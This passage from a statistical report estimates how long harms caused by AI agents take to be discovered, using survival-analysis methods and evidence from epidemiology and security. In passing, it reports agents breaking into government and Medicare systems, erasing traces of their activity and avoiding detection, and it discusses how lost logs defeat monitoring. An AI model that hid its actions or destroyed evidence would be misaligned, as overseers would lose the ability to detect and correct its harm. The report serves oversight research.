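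Ozment and Schechter avoided some of the tracing problem by studying vulnerabilities already present when their study period began. They followed the OpenBSD operating system for seven and a half years, and 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time were in the first version they examined. Half of those took at least 2.6 years to be reported. This figure is a minimum because the flaws predated that version by an unknown amount, and others from the same period may still have been undiscovered.

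Ablon and Bogart's average of 6.9 years is longer partly because it measures the time from when a private group has found a vulnerability and built a way to exploit it until the vulnerability becomes public. A quarter of these periods lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In any one year, outsiders independently found only about 6% of the group's vulnerabilities. The discovery delay, as defined here for agents, ends where this period begins. The 6.9 years are closer to the gap between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare break-in and its email to Services Australia, though that gap was much shorter.

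### Which delays carry over to agents

The software figures apply most directly to AI agents, because a coding agent can write vulnerabilities into a program just as a programmer can, and some may stay hidden for years. But all three studies used data from before AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities, so people who now search code with such models may find flaws sooner.

For other kinds of harm, a complete log of the agent's actions should help. Mandiant's investigators often lack such a log of an attacker's actions, because BRICKSTORM's users target network devices that can't run ordinary security software and many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that with dwell times of nearly 400 days, the record of how the attacker got in is gone by the time anyone looks. An agent's operator can record every command with its exact time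 and keep the record for as long as necessary. That removes most of the guesswork from dating an action, though the tracing problem remains if several agents and people edit the same file.

A log shortens the delay only if someone reads it, and the volume of entries makes that hard. The invented company from earlier has 100,000 consequential actions a month. Reviewing them by hand for one minute each would take about 1,700 hours, or ten people working full time, so most actions will get an automated check at best.

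Harmful actions may also look like ordinary work. North Korean IT workers are given accounts by their employers and expected to use company systems, much as agents are. The median time to discover them was 122 days, nearly nine times the overall median. Among frauds, false expense claims lasted a median of 18 months and thefts of cash on hand only 9, perhaps because a false claim looks much like a genuine one. An agent that pays refunds has permission to pay them, and a wrong refund looks like any other until someone checks whether the customer was entitled to it.

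Spies and fraudsters try to stay hidden. Only 11% of the frauds in ACFE's survey involved no concealment. Most of an agent's mistakes presumably involve none, although some agents have taken steps to avoid detection, so mistakes should be easier to find than fraud. But a fraud usually continues, which gives people more chances to notice it, whereas an agent may make a particular mistake only once. Colleagues can also notice a person's odd behaviour, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one such warning sign. An agent may behave exactly as before after making a wrong payment.

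Harm from agents could be discovered faster or more slowly than harm in these other fields, so none of their medians would be a safe estimate for agents. Agents are more likely to share the mixture of fast and slow discoveries. When an agent deletes a live database, the company finds out quickly, as it does when it receives a ransom note. If a company's agents cause many harms that obvious, its median delay will be short however long the other harms stay hidden.

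### Detection in seconds

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) reports much faster detection by a system that checks an AI agent's work after each step and tries to repair any damage. Each rule in the system specifies which tool triggers it, what counts as an incident, described in plain language, and how to respond. For example, whenever the agent runs Python code, a rule might check whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. After a rule was triggered, the system took an average of 6.9 seconds to recognize an incident for coding agents, 8.6 seconds for agents in a simulated household and 11.7 seconds for agents using a web browser.

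Xiao and colleagues say these times are not comparable with dwell time, which covers whole incidents and often runs to days or months. The times show how fast the check runs when a suitable rule exists and the harm is visible straight after the step. The researchers wrote rules by hand for the types of risk in their test tasks, and the system detected more than 90% of the incidents. When OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the rules, the system detected about 85% of incidents in the coding tasks. Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow. For example, a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave might miss other dangerous objects.

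The long delays would come from incidents that match no rule. In another invented example, a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful actions within 12 seconds, and people discover the other 10 after an average of 100 days. The median delay is at most 12 seconds, but the mean is about ten days. If the company reported only the monitor's response time, it would leave out nearly all the time that harm stayed hidden.

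False alarms could slow discovery too. AIR raised none in 85 harmless tasks, although the agents completed only 53 of them. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, or 3,500 false alarms per 100,000 tasks. Reviewers facing that many might start to dismiss real alerts, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with flags about faulty training tasks.

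## Why a short observation window understates the harm rate

Harms can take anywhere from seconds to years to discover, so a company has to decide how long to wait before counting them. The simplest rule is to follow every action for the same length of time, called the observation window, and count only the harms discovered within it. A short window gives a result sooner, but it understates the harm rate because it misses harms discovered later. The size of the understatement depends on the discovery curve.

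### The window formula

A fixed window checks every action at the same age, w, so the earlier formula for the discovered-to-date rate applies with w as the age:

rate seen in window w = eventually discovered rate × F(w)

For the invented company, that is 80 × (1 − e^(−w/3)) harms per 100,000 actions, with w in months.

| Window | Harms seen per 100,000 actions | Share of the 80 discoverable harms | Share of all 100 harms |
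|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23 | 28% | 23% |
| 3 months | 51 | 63% | 51% |
| 6 months | 69 | 86% | 69% |
| 12 months | 79 | 98% | 79% |

After a year the count is still 21 short of the 100 harms that exist, and waiting longer would add only one more.

A company can also use the formula in reverse to estimate total harms from the number it has seen. If it sees 23 harms in a month and knows that F(1) is 0.28, it can divide 23 by 0.28 to get about 80. But the division magnifies errors. With only 23 harms, chance variation leaves a range of roughly 50 to 120. If the company also assumes a mean delay of two or six months instead of the correct three, its estimate becomes 58 or 150. With a twelve-month window, the same two mistakes give 79 and 91.

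A harm rate therefore means little unless it is reported with its observation window. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) make this point about the share of patients who die of a disease in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*. Researchers rarely state the period over which they count deaths, though a precise figure would include it, such as the one-month risk of death from Ebola.

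### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

For example, a fixed six-month window excludes everything the agent did in the last six months. Lipsitch and colleagues list this kind of restriction among the remedies for delayed reporting, but warn that it can leave very few cases to analyze early in an outbreak.

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958, uses actions of every age. For each age at which someone discovered a harm, it takes all the actions that had reached that age with no earlier discovery and calculates the share that still had no known harm afterward. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives an estimate of the chance that an action still has no known harm at that age.

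The ten actions in this example are invented, and far more harmful than real ones, to make the steps easy to see. People discovered harm from three of them, after 1, 3 and 6 months. The other seven have no known harm, and on the day of counting they are 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 11 and 12 months old.

| Age in months | Actions still followed | What happens at this age | Share with no known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
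| 1 | 10 | One harm discovered | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | Two actions reach the day of counting | 0.90 |
| 3 | 7 | One harm discovered | 0.90 × 6/7 = 0.77 |
| 4 | 6 | Two actions reach the day of counting | 0.77 |
| 6 | 4 | One harm discovered | 0.77 × 3/4 = 0.58 |
| 8 to 12 | 3 | The last three reach the day of counting | 0.58 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance that someone discovers harm within six months of an action is 42%. Dividing three harms by ten actions gives 30%, which is lower because four of the ten actions are less than six months old and their harm may not have come to light yet. If the three harmful actions took place 9, 10 and 12 months ago, counting only the six actions that are at least six months old would give 50%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is lower than that because it also uses the months that the four younger actions have gone without a discovered harm. Ten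 actions are too few to make any of these figures precise.

Each discovery in the table is a single harm, but each lowers the curve by more than the one before (10, 13 and 19 percentage points) because fewer actions remain under observation. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) therefore advises analysts to look at the number of events per unit of time near the end of the curve rather than the size of the steps.

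At the invented company, Kaplan-Meier can combine three monthly cohorts of 100,000 actions each, which are now one, two and three months old and have 23, 39 and 51 known harms. Pooling them gives 113 harms in 300,000 actions, or 0.038%. Kaplan-Meier instead calculates a separate rate for each month after the action. People discovered 69 harms in the first month out of 300,000 actions, 32 in the second out of 200,000, and 12 in the third out of 100,000, or 23, 16 and 12 per 100,000. At rates this low, adding them gives nearly the same result as multiplying the monthly shares of actions with no discovered harm. The total is 0.051% by the age of three months, the same as the window formula gives.

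This is an estimate of the chance that someone discovers harm from an executed action by the time the action reaches a given age. It leaves out harms that nobody finds, so it is not the residual harm rate. The method also assumes that people will discover harm from this month's actions as quickly as they did from older ones, and it ignores events, such as log deletion, that can make discovery impossible.

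*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves to show how many steps AI agents waited before giving in and taking a small reward. In each of 84,540 trials, the agent could take that reward at once or wait up to 20 steps for a larger one. The experimenters saw each failure as it happened, so the curves contain no discovery delay.

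### Why a flat curve does not prove that discovery has ended

The curve of discovered harm can go flat before people have found all the harm. Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they estimate the share of patients who are cured and will never die of the disease. According to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024), judging a long plateau by eye can lead to an overestimate of that share. The corresponding mistake for agents is to take the curve's level as final, which leaves out harm that people will discover later.

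Even a large dataset can end well before the harm rate reaches its final level. In a registry that followed 30,743 men with prostate cancer for up to 6.9 years, the curve ended at 82.6% free of death from the cancer. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time in Cure Models*, fitted a model that includes a cured group and estimated that the curve would level off at 76.9%. By that estimate, about 23% would eventually die of the cancer, but the records had captured only about 17%. Getting within half a percentage point of the final level would take another 13 years of follow-up. These figures assume that deaths keep following the fitted curve after the data end, and the fit is already imperfect at 6.9 years, where the fitted curve is at about 84% compared with the observed 82.6%.

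With agents, a curve of discovered harms can also go flat because nobody is searching. In mid-July 2026, a curve for break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations would have shown no discoveries, although one break-in had happened about six months earlier. Waiting more months without searching would have made the curve no more informative.

### The effect of growth

So far we have assumed that the invented company's agent executes the same number of actions every month. If its use is growing, recent actions make up a larger share of the total, and harm from those actions has had the least time to be discovered.

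Let the number of actions per month grow at a continuous rate g, with the same share of them causing discoverable harm throughout. For every such harm from today's actions, there were e^(−gs) from actions s months ago. If growth has gone on for long enough, the ages of all discoverable harms to date follow the density g·e^(−gs). People have discovered a share F(s) of the harms that are s months old, so the share known overall is

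∫ g·e^(−gs) F(s) ds = ∫ e^(−gs) f(s) ds

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The right-hand side follows from integration by parts. If the hazard of discovery is a constant λ, then f(s) = λe^(−λs) and the share known is

λ/(λ + g).

*Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2019) applies the same integral to epidemics, where deaths lag behind infections. In its Ebola example, cases double every 20 days and death follows notification by nine days on average, so dividing deaths by cases gives only 76% of the true death rate.

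If use of the agent doubles every four months, g is about 0.17 per month. This doubling time is assumed, not measured. With a mean discovery delay of three months, λ is 0.33 per month and the company knows of 66% of its discoverable harms. If use doubled once a year, the company would know of 85%. If use doubled every four months but the mean delay were a year, it would know of only 32%.

Waiting doesn't correct the understatement while the growth lasts. After a year, the company knows of 98% of the discoverable harms from any single month but only 66% of those from all months together, because new actions are added faster than old harms are discovered. Its overall rate of known harm stays at about 0.053%, roughly half the residual harm rate of 0.1%.

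The undercount depends on how the delays are distributed as well as on their mean. Lipsitch and colleagues give a rule of thumb for a fixed delay: the count is too low by a factor equal to the epidemic's growth during that delay. For the invented company, growth over a fixed three-month delay would be a factor of 1.7, so only 59% of discoverable harms would be known. Exponentially distributed delays with the same mean give 66%, because some discoveries come early.

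Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tried the exponential correction on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using only data up to 27 March, they estimated that 18.1% of patients would die, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. By the end of the outbreak, 17.2% had died. The method overestimated deaths at the very start. It also treated the average time from symptoms to death, 35.9 days, as known, whereas a company would usually have to estimate its discovery delay from the harms it has already found.

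### Right truncation

Those harms are right-truncated, like the public incidents from 2026: a harm with a delay of s months can be in the company's records only if the action is at least s months old. When use grows at rate g, a share e^(−gs) of all actions is that old. The recorded delays therefore follow the density e^(−gs) f(s), rescaled so that it adds up to one. For exponential delays, this is another exponential with a mean of

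1/(λ + g).

At the invented company, the mean delay among known harms is about 2.0 months, although the true mean is 3, because late discoveries are missing from the data. If the company used the shorter figure, it would conclude that people discover 78% of discoverable harms within three months, when the correct share is 63%. To correct for late discoveries, it would then scale up the 51 harms it saw in that window to 65 instead of 80.

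Truncation shortens the recorded delays even without growth, and growth shortens them further by adding recent cases. A company that logs every action can avoid this by using the Kaplan-Meier estimator, because it knows how many actions have no known harm and how old they are. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that leaving out censored records truncates the data and makes the estimated delay too short. A company that records only confirmed harms has this problem because it leaves out the actions with no known harm.

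The error can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the incubation period of COVID-19, the time from infection to symptoms, from 65 cases known by 20 January 2020. The mean was 3.5 days without a correction for truncation and 4.7 days with one. Data up to 9 February gave a corrected mean of 4.8 days, which suggests that the early correction was about right. The gap can be wider for slower harms. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, studied 64 French reports of lymphoma in patients who had taken a class of anti-inflammatory drugs. In one of their models, the mean time from first treatment to lymphoma was 135 weeks without a correction for truncation and 193 weeks with one.

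Corrections of this kind need assumptions about delays too long to appear in the data. A list of incidents from actions taken in the last ten months, for example, cannot include an eleven-month delay. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain that such data are equally compatible with there being many longer delays and with there being none. They also caution that a minority of cases may take far longer than the rest, which early data would not reveal.

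### The wrong mix of harms

A short window also overstates the share of obvious harms in a mixture of that kind. Another invented company's agents cause 100 harms. Fifty are obvious, such as deleted databases, and people discover them after a week on average (0.25 month). The other fifty are wrong entries in rarely used records, which take a year on average to discover. Both groups have a constant hazard of discovery. In a one-month window, the company would find about 49 of the obvious harms and 4 of the slow ones, and would conclude that more than nine in ten of its harms are obvious, when only half are.

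In the second month, people find only about five more. The discovery curve has almost levelled off, yet 42 of the 100 harms are still undiscovered. A six-month window would find 20 of the slow harms, and a two-year window would find only 43 of them.

The distortion can mislead a company about which safeguards work. Suppose one new check would prevent half the obvious harms and another would prevent half the slow harms, which is 25 harms each. The first would cut the one-month count from 53 to about 29, but the second would cut it only to 51, and the company might well drop the second check as useless.

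The dated incidents from 2026 show the same pattern on a small scale. A one-month window would have included the three incidents that were found by live monitoring or the affected party and whose delays are known. It would have missed Anthropic's break-ins from January and April, which only retrospective reviews found. Someone using that window could conclude that monitoring and victims find everything and that searching old records is a waste of money.

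### Whether old actions still matter

A company that updates its agent every few weeks may reasonably object that a harm rate measured over twelve months describes a system that no longer exists. The model, its instructions and its safeguards will all have changed by the time the window closes, so a rate of 0.08% for last year's version is weak evidence about this year's.

Replacing an agent doesn't undo the harm it did, and the people affected may still need to change passwords, correct their records or ask for their money back. The company can also use old actions to estimate how long harms take to surface, which it can't yet learn from new ones. If a new version has 12 known harms per 100,000 actions after a month, and experience with earlier versions shows that 28% of discoverable harms surface in that time, the company should expect about 43 per 100,000 eventually. *Learning Survival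 Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) formalizes this approach by fitting a model to a group with complete follow-up, then applying some of its parameters to a group that was observed only briefly. The method works if those parameters are the same in both groups.

With agents, discovery delays may change from one version to the next. If the company improved its monitoring when it released the new version, the mean delay might have fallen from three months to one. Then 63% of the discoverable harms would surface in the first month, and the estimated total based on the 12 known harms would be 19, not 42. The dates of the 12 discoveries would hardly help to show which mean is correct, because six or seven should fall in the first half of the month if the mean is three months, and seven or eight if it is one month.

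So the company has to check whether its discovery delays have changed, which requires following old actions for longer. If it replaced its agent every three months and judged each version only by the harm discovered in those three months, it would never count a harm that took four months to find, even if every version caused it.

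## When discovery competes with lost evidence and silent repair

Following old actions for longer helps only while their harms can still be discovered. By the time anyone looks, the log entry, the damaged file, or the customer who would have complained may be gone. The calculations so far treated all 80 of the invented company's discoverable harms as if they stayed discoverable forever.

### How the chance of discovery ends

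The simplest reason a harm is never discovered is that the logs were deleted. Information Age reports that OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI could do this only because it still had the records. A company can also retire the affected system and wipe its disks. A customer who would have queried a wrong invoice may close the account or go out of business.

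Silent repair is harder to spot because nobody asks what went wrong when someone restores a missing file from a backup or the next monthly update overwrites a wrong number. The agent in the Medicare portal created a small test file on the server, which an administrator could easily have deleted in a routine clean-up. A repair rules out discovery only if it also removes the last usable evidence. On the German wiki, the edit history survived the moderators' clean-up, so discovery was still possible.

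In this report, a competing event is one that permanently prevents discovery. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) uses a wider definition that includes events that only change the chance of the outcome being studied. One of its examples is a breast cancer patient who has her ovaries removed, which makes ovarian cancer much less likely. If a backup exists or the customer might still complain, deleting a log lowers the hazard of discovery but is not a competing event under the narrower definition.

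Whether lost evidence counts as a competing event or as ordinary censoring depends on the question. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) separates two questions that analysts often confuse. For agents, the first is what harm people will discover given that some evidence is deleted. Deletion is then a competing event, because once the only evidence of an action is gone, nobody will ever discover its harm. The second is what harm people would discover if the evidence had lasted. Deletion then works like censoring, because it hides whether and when people would have discovered the harm.

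| Event | What will people discover? | What would they discover had the evidence lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| The day of counting arrives | Censoring | Censoring |
| The company deletes the only log | Competing event | Censoring |
| The company wipes the only affected system | Competing event | Censoring |
| A repair removes the last trace of the harm | Competing event | Censoring |
| The customer closes down and nobody keeps its records | Competing event | Censoring |
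| The customer changes supplier but keeps its records | Censoring | Censoring |

In the last row, the customer may still discover the harm, but the company may never hear about it.

The second question also requires specifying how the evidence would have lasted, such as by keeping every log for a year. "If the customer had stayed" is vaguer, because a customer who stayed for a discount might check invoices less carefully than one who stayed for the service.

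### Two hazards and the cumulative incidence

Suppose the invented company's evidence disappears at a constant hazard of 1/6 per month, while people still discover harms at 1/3 per month. The 80 harms are now the ones people would discover if the evidence lasted.

These two rates are cause-specific hazards. Each is the chance per unit of time that one particular event happens to a harm, counting only harms that are still undiscovered and still have their evidence. Write α₁(t) for the hazard of discovery and α₂(t) for the hazard of losing the evidence. The share of harms to which neither has happened by age t is

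S(t) = exp(−∫ [α₁(s) + α₂(s)] ds)

and the share that people have discovered by age t is

F₁(t) = ∫ α₁(s) S(s) ds,

with both integrals running from 0 to t. The second formula is the cumulative incidence function. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, stress that it depends on both hazards. Even if reviewers work at the same speed, they will discover fewer harms if the evidence disappears faster.

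With the invented company's constant hazards, the formula becomes

F₁(t) = (2/3)(1 − e^(−t/2)).

People will therefore discover only two thirds of the 80 harms, or about 53, because the evidence for the other 27 will disappear before anyone finds it. The rate of eventually discovered harm falls from 0.08% to 0.053%, while the residual harm rate stays at 0.1%. After three months, people will have discovered 52% of the 80 harms, or 41. An analyst who treats the losses as censoring and calculates one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gets 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, which is 51 harms.

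Medical guides such as *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* call the higher figure an overestimate, which is true if the company wants to know what people will discover. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* describes it more exactly as the risk "as if nothing else could happen before". For the invented company, 63% is the correct estimate of what people would have discovered had the evidence lasted, but only because the example gives every harm the same chance of losing its evidence. In practice, the loss can depend on the harmful action itself. For example, a security firm found that OpenAI's agents had tried to erase traces of their activity, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*.

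Losing evidence also makes discovery look faster than it is. The mean delay among the 53 discovered harms is two months instead of three, because evidence is more likely to disappear before discovery when a harm would have taken longer to find. If the hazard of loss doubled to 1/3, people would discover only 40 of the 80 harms, and the mean recorded delay would fall to a month and a half. A company's average discovery delay may therefore keep shrinking because it is losing evidence sooner.

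### The Aalen-Johansen estimator by hand

The Aalen-Johansen estimator calculates the cumulative incidence from actions of different ages. Satagopan and colleagues break it into two steps. The first is an ordinary Kaplan-Meier calculation that counts discovery and loss of evidence alike as events, which gives the share of actions with neither. The second takes each age at which someone discovered a harm and multiplies the share with neither event just before that age by the fraction of the remaining actions whose harm came to light. Adding up the results gives

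F₁(t) = sum of S(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ over all ages tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of discoveries at age tᵢ and nᵢ is the number of actions still followed just before it.

The ten invented actions from the Kaplan-Meier example can be used here too, with one change. In that example, two actions left at four months because the day of counting arrived. Here, they leave at four months because the company deleted their only logs.

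| Age in months | Actions still followed | What happens | Share with neither event | Share discovered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | One harm discovered | 9/10 = 0.900 | 1/10 = 0.100 |
| 2 | 9 | Two actions reach the day of counting | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 7 | One harm discovered | 0.900 × 6/7 = 0.771 | 0.100 + 0.900 × 1/7 = 0.229 |
| 4 | 6 | Two logs deleted | 0.771 × 4/6 = 0.514 | 0.229 |
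| 6 | 4 | One harm discovered | 0.514 × 3/4 = 0.386 | 0.229 + 0.514 × 1/4 = 0.357 |

The estimated chance that someone discovers harm from an action within six months is 35.7%. The chance that the action's log disappears first is 0.771 × 2/6, or 25.7%. In the remaining 38.6% of cases, neither happens within six months.

Kaplan-Meier gave 42% for the same three discoveries, and the difference comes from the last one. Four actions remained at six months and one of them turned out to be harmful, so Kaplan-Meier in effect assumes that a quarter of the two deleted actions would also have turned out harmful then. Aalen-Johansen assumes only that nobody will discover any harm from the deleted actions.

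### What the Fine-Gray model estimates

A company may also want to compare the discovery of harm between groups of actions, such as those of two departments. A common tool is the regression model that Fine and Gray published in 1999. It models the subdistribution hazard:

λ(t) = −d log[1 − F₁(t)]/dt

This is the rate of discovery among all undiscovered harms, including those whose evidence is gone. *A Fast and Scalable Implementation Method for Competing Risks Data* (2019) mentions that Fine and Gray themselves considered this group somewhat counterfactual, since some of its members can no longer have the event.

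Putter and colleagues show how the two kinds of hazard are related:

λ(t) = r(t) × α₁(t), where r(t) = S(t)/[1 − F₁(t)]

The factor r(t) is the share of undiscovered harms that someone could still discover. It starts at 1 and falls as evidence disappears. At the invented company, r(t) is 0.46 after three months, so the subdistribution hazard is only 0.15 per month, even though people still discover the remaining discoverable harms at 0.33 per month.

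A Fine-Gray coefficient can therefore differ from zero even when two departments search equally fast. Suppose both discover harms at a hazard of 1/3 per month, but one loses evidence at 1/6 per month and the other at 1/3. After three months, the first has discovered 52% of its discoverable harms and the second 43%. A Fine-Gray model fitted to those months would give a ratio of about 0.8 for the second department relative to the first. The second department's reviewers are just as fast but have less left to find, so a manager who reads the ratio as a measure of search speed might wrongly conclude that they are a fifth slower. The ratio is still useful for showing that a smaller share of harms is discovered in the second department.

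The gap can be large in real data. Putter and colleagues analysed 1,835 adult transplant recipients with leukaemia. Among patients who were still alive and had not relapsed, the high-risk group relapsed at about 3.1 times the rate of the low-risk group, but the Fine-Gray ratio was only about 1.9. High-risk patients also died without relapsing at about 3.3 times the low-risk group's rate, so many of them never had the chance to relapse.

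Comparing cause-specific hazards avoids this problem but has another. Young and colleagues warn that hazard ratios generally can't be read as causal effects, whichever hazard the analyst chooses. If a better search tool finds all the easy harms in its first month, only hard ones remain in the second, and its hazard may then drop below the old tool's. Comparing the share discovered by a fixed age avoids this flaw, provided the two groups of actions were alike to begin with.

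### A fixed 90-day deletion rule

So far we have assumed that evidence disappears at random times, but many companies delete logs on a schedule. The table shows how many of the 80 harms the invented company would discover if evidence lasted forever, if it disappeared at random at a rate of 1/6 per month, and if the company deleted every log after 90 days. For the last column, we treat 90 days as three months and assume that people discover harm only through logs.

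| Age | Evidence lasts | Random loss | Deletion after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| 3 months | 51 | 41 | 51 |
| 6 months | 69 | 51 | 51 |
| 12 months | 79 | 53 | 51 |
| Eventually | 80 | 53 | 51 |

Under the 90-day rule, there are no losses before the deadline, so Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen give the same result until then. At the deadline, all discovery through logs stops, and the curve goes flat with 29 harms still hidden.

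Random loss and the 90-day rule lead to nearly the same number of discoveries, but they leave the analyst with different evidence about the undiscovered harms. With random loss, 37% of actions still have their evidence at six months. If those actions resemble the rest, the analyst can use them to estimate how many more harms people would have discovered if no evidence had been lost. With the 90-day rule, no action older than 90 days has a log, so the analyst has no such group. This violates the condition that Young and colleagues call positivity, which requires that among actions with any given history, some escape the loss. The analyst can then only extend the curve from the first 90 days and assume that it keeps its shape. Keeping the logs of a small random sample of actions for longer would provide the missing comparison group.

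A rule like this could have hidden some of the harms from 2026. The Medicare break-in was at most 54 days old when OpenAI recorded it, so its log would have survived. The earliest incident from Anthropic's July search was 85 to 114 days old and might not have been found. Forrester's *Four AI Escapes Just Redefined “Responsible AI”* says such a delay "outlasts a lot of log retention". Anthropic's January incident was at least 182 days old when staff came across it, well past the deadline.

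### What one channel would find without the others

Discovery channels also compete with each other. Once a log review has found a harm, nobody can observe when the customer would have complained about it. An analyst can treat each channel as a separate cause, with its own cause-specific hazard and cumulative incidence. The cumulative incidence curves add up to the total share of harms discovered. They show the share each channel found first, but not what a company would lose by closing a channel.

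Return to the invented company with evidence that lasts, and suppose log reviews discover 60 of the 80 harms and customers' complaints the other 20. In both groups, the delays are exponential with a mean of three months. Two very different situations would produce exactly these records:

- Either channel could find any of the 80 harms. Log reviews find them at a hazard of 1/4 per month and customers at 1/12, independently of each other.
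- Only log reviews can find 60 of the harms, and only customers can find the other 20. Each channel finds its own harms at a hazard of 1/3 per month.

If the company stopped reviewing logs, customers in the first situation would discover 51 of the harms within a year and all 80 eventually. In the second, they would discover 20 and never find the other 60. The company can't tell from its records which situation it is in, even with millions of actions.

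Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* that this is a general problem. He asked how long animals exposed to several causes of death would survive if only one cause existed. A model with independent causes can exactly reproduce any observed pattern of deaths, and infinitely many models with dependent causes can too, which means a good fit is not evidence that the causes are independent.

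Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. In one of Tsiatis's examples, two causes of death depend on each other, and 67% of animals would reach age 4 (in arbitrary units) if the first were the only cause. A calculation that assumes independence gives 30%, even with no other mistakes.

Measured characteristics of each case can sometimes make the separate causes identifiable. For agents, these might include the customer's size or the kind of action. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which this works, but they apply to particular families of models, so the result replaces the assumption of independence with assumptions about the form of the model. A more direct method is an experiment in which the company exempts a random sample of actions from log review. This shows what customers find on their own, but leaves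 some harm undiscovered for longer.

Without an experiment, the company can still calculate limits on how many harms customers alone would have found. After three months, customers have reported 13 harms and the two channels together have found 51. Customers alone would have found at least 13, as long as closing log review doesn't change how they behave. They would have found at most 51, because one of the channels has already found any harm they would have reported by then. After a year, the limits are 20 and 79. They are wide, but they require no assumption about whether the channels are independent.

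### Which actions each curve describes

The 52% and 63% are shares of the 80 discoverable harms, and a real company doesn't know that total. It can't tell which of the actions with deleted logs were harmful, so it can't calculate either percentage from its records. It can learn from its confirmed harms alone which channel found each one and how long discovery took, but those delays are right-truncated.

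The company can estimate both curves for all executed actions, since it knows when it deleted each log, whether or not the action was harmful. Suppose every action at the invented company, harmful or not, loses its log at a hazard of 1/6 per month. After three months, 39% of the logs are gone and people have discovered harm from 41 of the 100,000 actions. Aalen-Johansen gives 0.041%, and Kaplan-Meier with deletions as censoring gives 0.051%. These correspond to the 52% and the 63%, but they are shares of all executed actions, a total the company knows. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events are at least as numerous as the events of interest or make up more than 10% of all cases. Deleted logs easily meet both conditions.

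Silent repairs leave no such record. When someone quietly repairs the damage from an action, the company's records still list that action as having no known harm. An analyst who doesn't know about the repair will keep the action among those still followed, as Fine and Gray deliberately do with competing events. The resulting curve correctly estimates what people will discover, but not how much more they would have discovered without the repairs. To estimate that, the company would have to record every repair, including those where nobody knows the cause.

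For deleted logs, a sensitivity analysis can show how much the higher figure depends on independence. Let k be the rate at which actions with deleted logs would have led to discoveries, compared with actions of the same age that kept theirs. Kaplan-Meier assumes that k is 1. For the invented company, the number of harms that people would have discovered within three months had the logs lasted is approximately

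41 + 9k per 100,000 actions.

The total is 46 if k is one half and about 60 if k is 2, which could happen if agents that cause harm are also more likely to damage their own logs. The company can also work backwards from the rate of harm at which it would withdraw the agent. If that rate is 70 per 100,000 actions, k would have to be about 3 to reach it, and people who know why the logs disappeared can judge whether that is plausible.

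Without assumptions about the deleted logs, the limits on the number of harmful actions are too wide to be useful. The company knows of 41 harmful actions, but in principle all of the roughly 39,000 actions without a log could have been harmful too.

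## Projecting late discoveries from the delays of earlier months

A company that keeps its logs can use the discovery delays from older months to estimate how many harms from recent months people have yet to discover. Insurers have long made similar estimates, because they have to set money aside for claims that may arrive years after the accident. They call these claims "incurred but not reported", or IBNR. Bornhuetter and Ferguson's 1972 paper, *The Actuary and IBNR*, argued that IBNR should also cover known claims that turn out to cost more than expected. The equivalent for an agent is a known break-in that proves worse than it first looked, as the Medicare one did. The examples below count harms but ignore their severity. They also assume that the invented company loses no evidence, so people eventually discover 80 harms from each month's actions.

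### The development triangle

Actuaries put claims in a table with one row per accident year and one column per year of age. In the invented company's table, each row is a monthly cohort (all the actions executed in one month), and each column gives the number of harms discovered by a given age. On 1 May the January cohort is four months old and the April cohort is one month old, so the known counts form a triangle. Projections are in italics.

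| Cohort | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 23 | 39 | 51 | 59 |
| February | 23 | 39 | 51 | *59* |
| March | 23 | 39 | *51* | *59* |
| April | 23 | *39* | *51* | *59* |

The chain-ladder method fills in the italics. For each age k it calculates a growth factor from the cohorts old enough to have both counts:

f_k = (sum of counts at age k + 1) / (sum of the same cohorts' counts at age k)

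The factor from one month to two is (39 + 39 + 39)/(23 + 23 + 23), or 1.70. The next two factors are 102/78 = 1.31 and 59/51 = 1.16. Multiplying April's 23 harms by all three gives 59. The company knows of 172 harms from the four cohorts, and the last column of the completed table totals 236, so the method predicts 64 more discoveries.

### The missing tail

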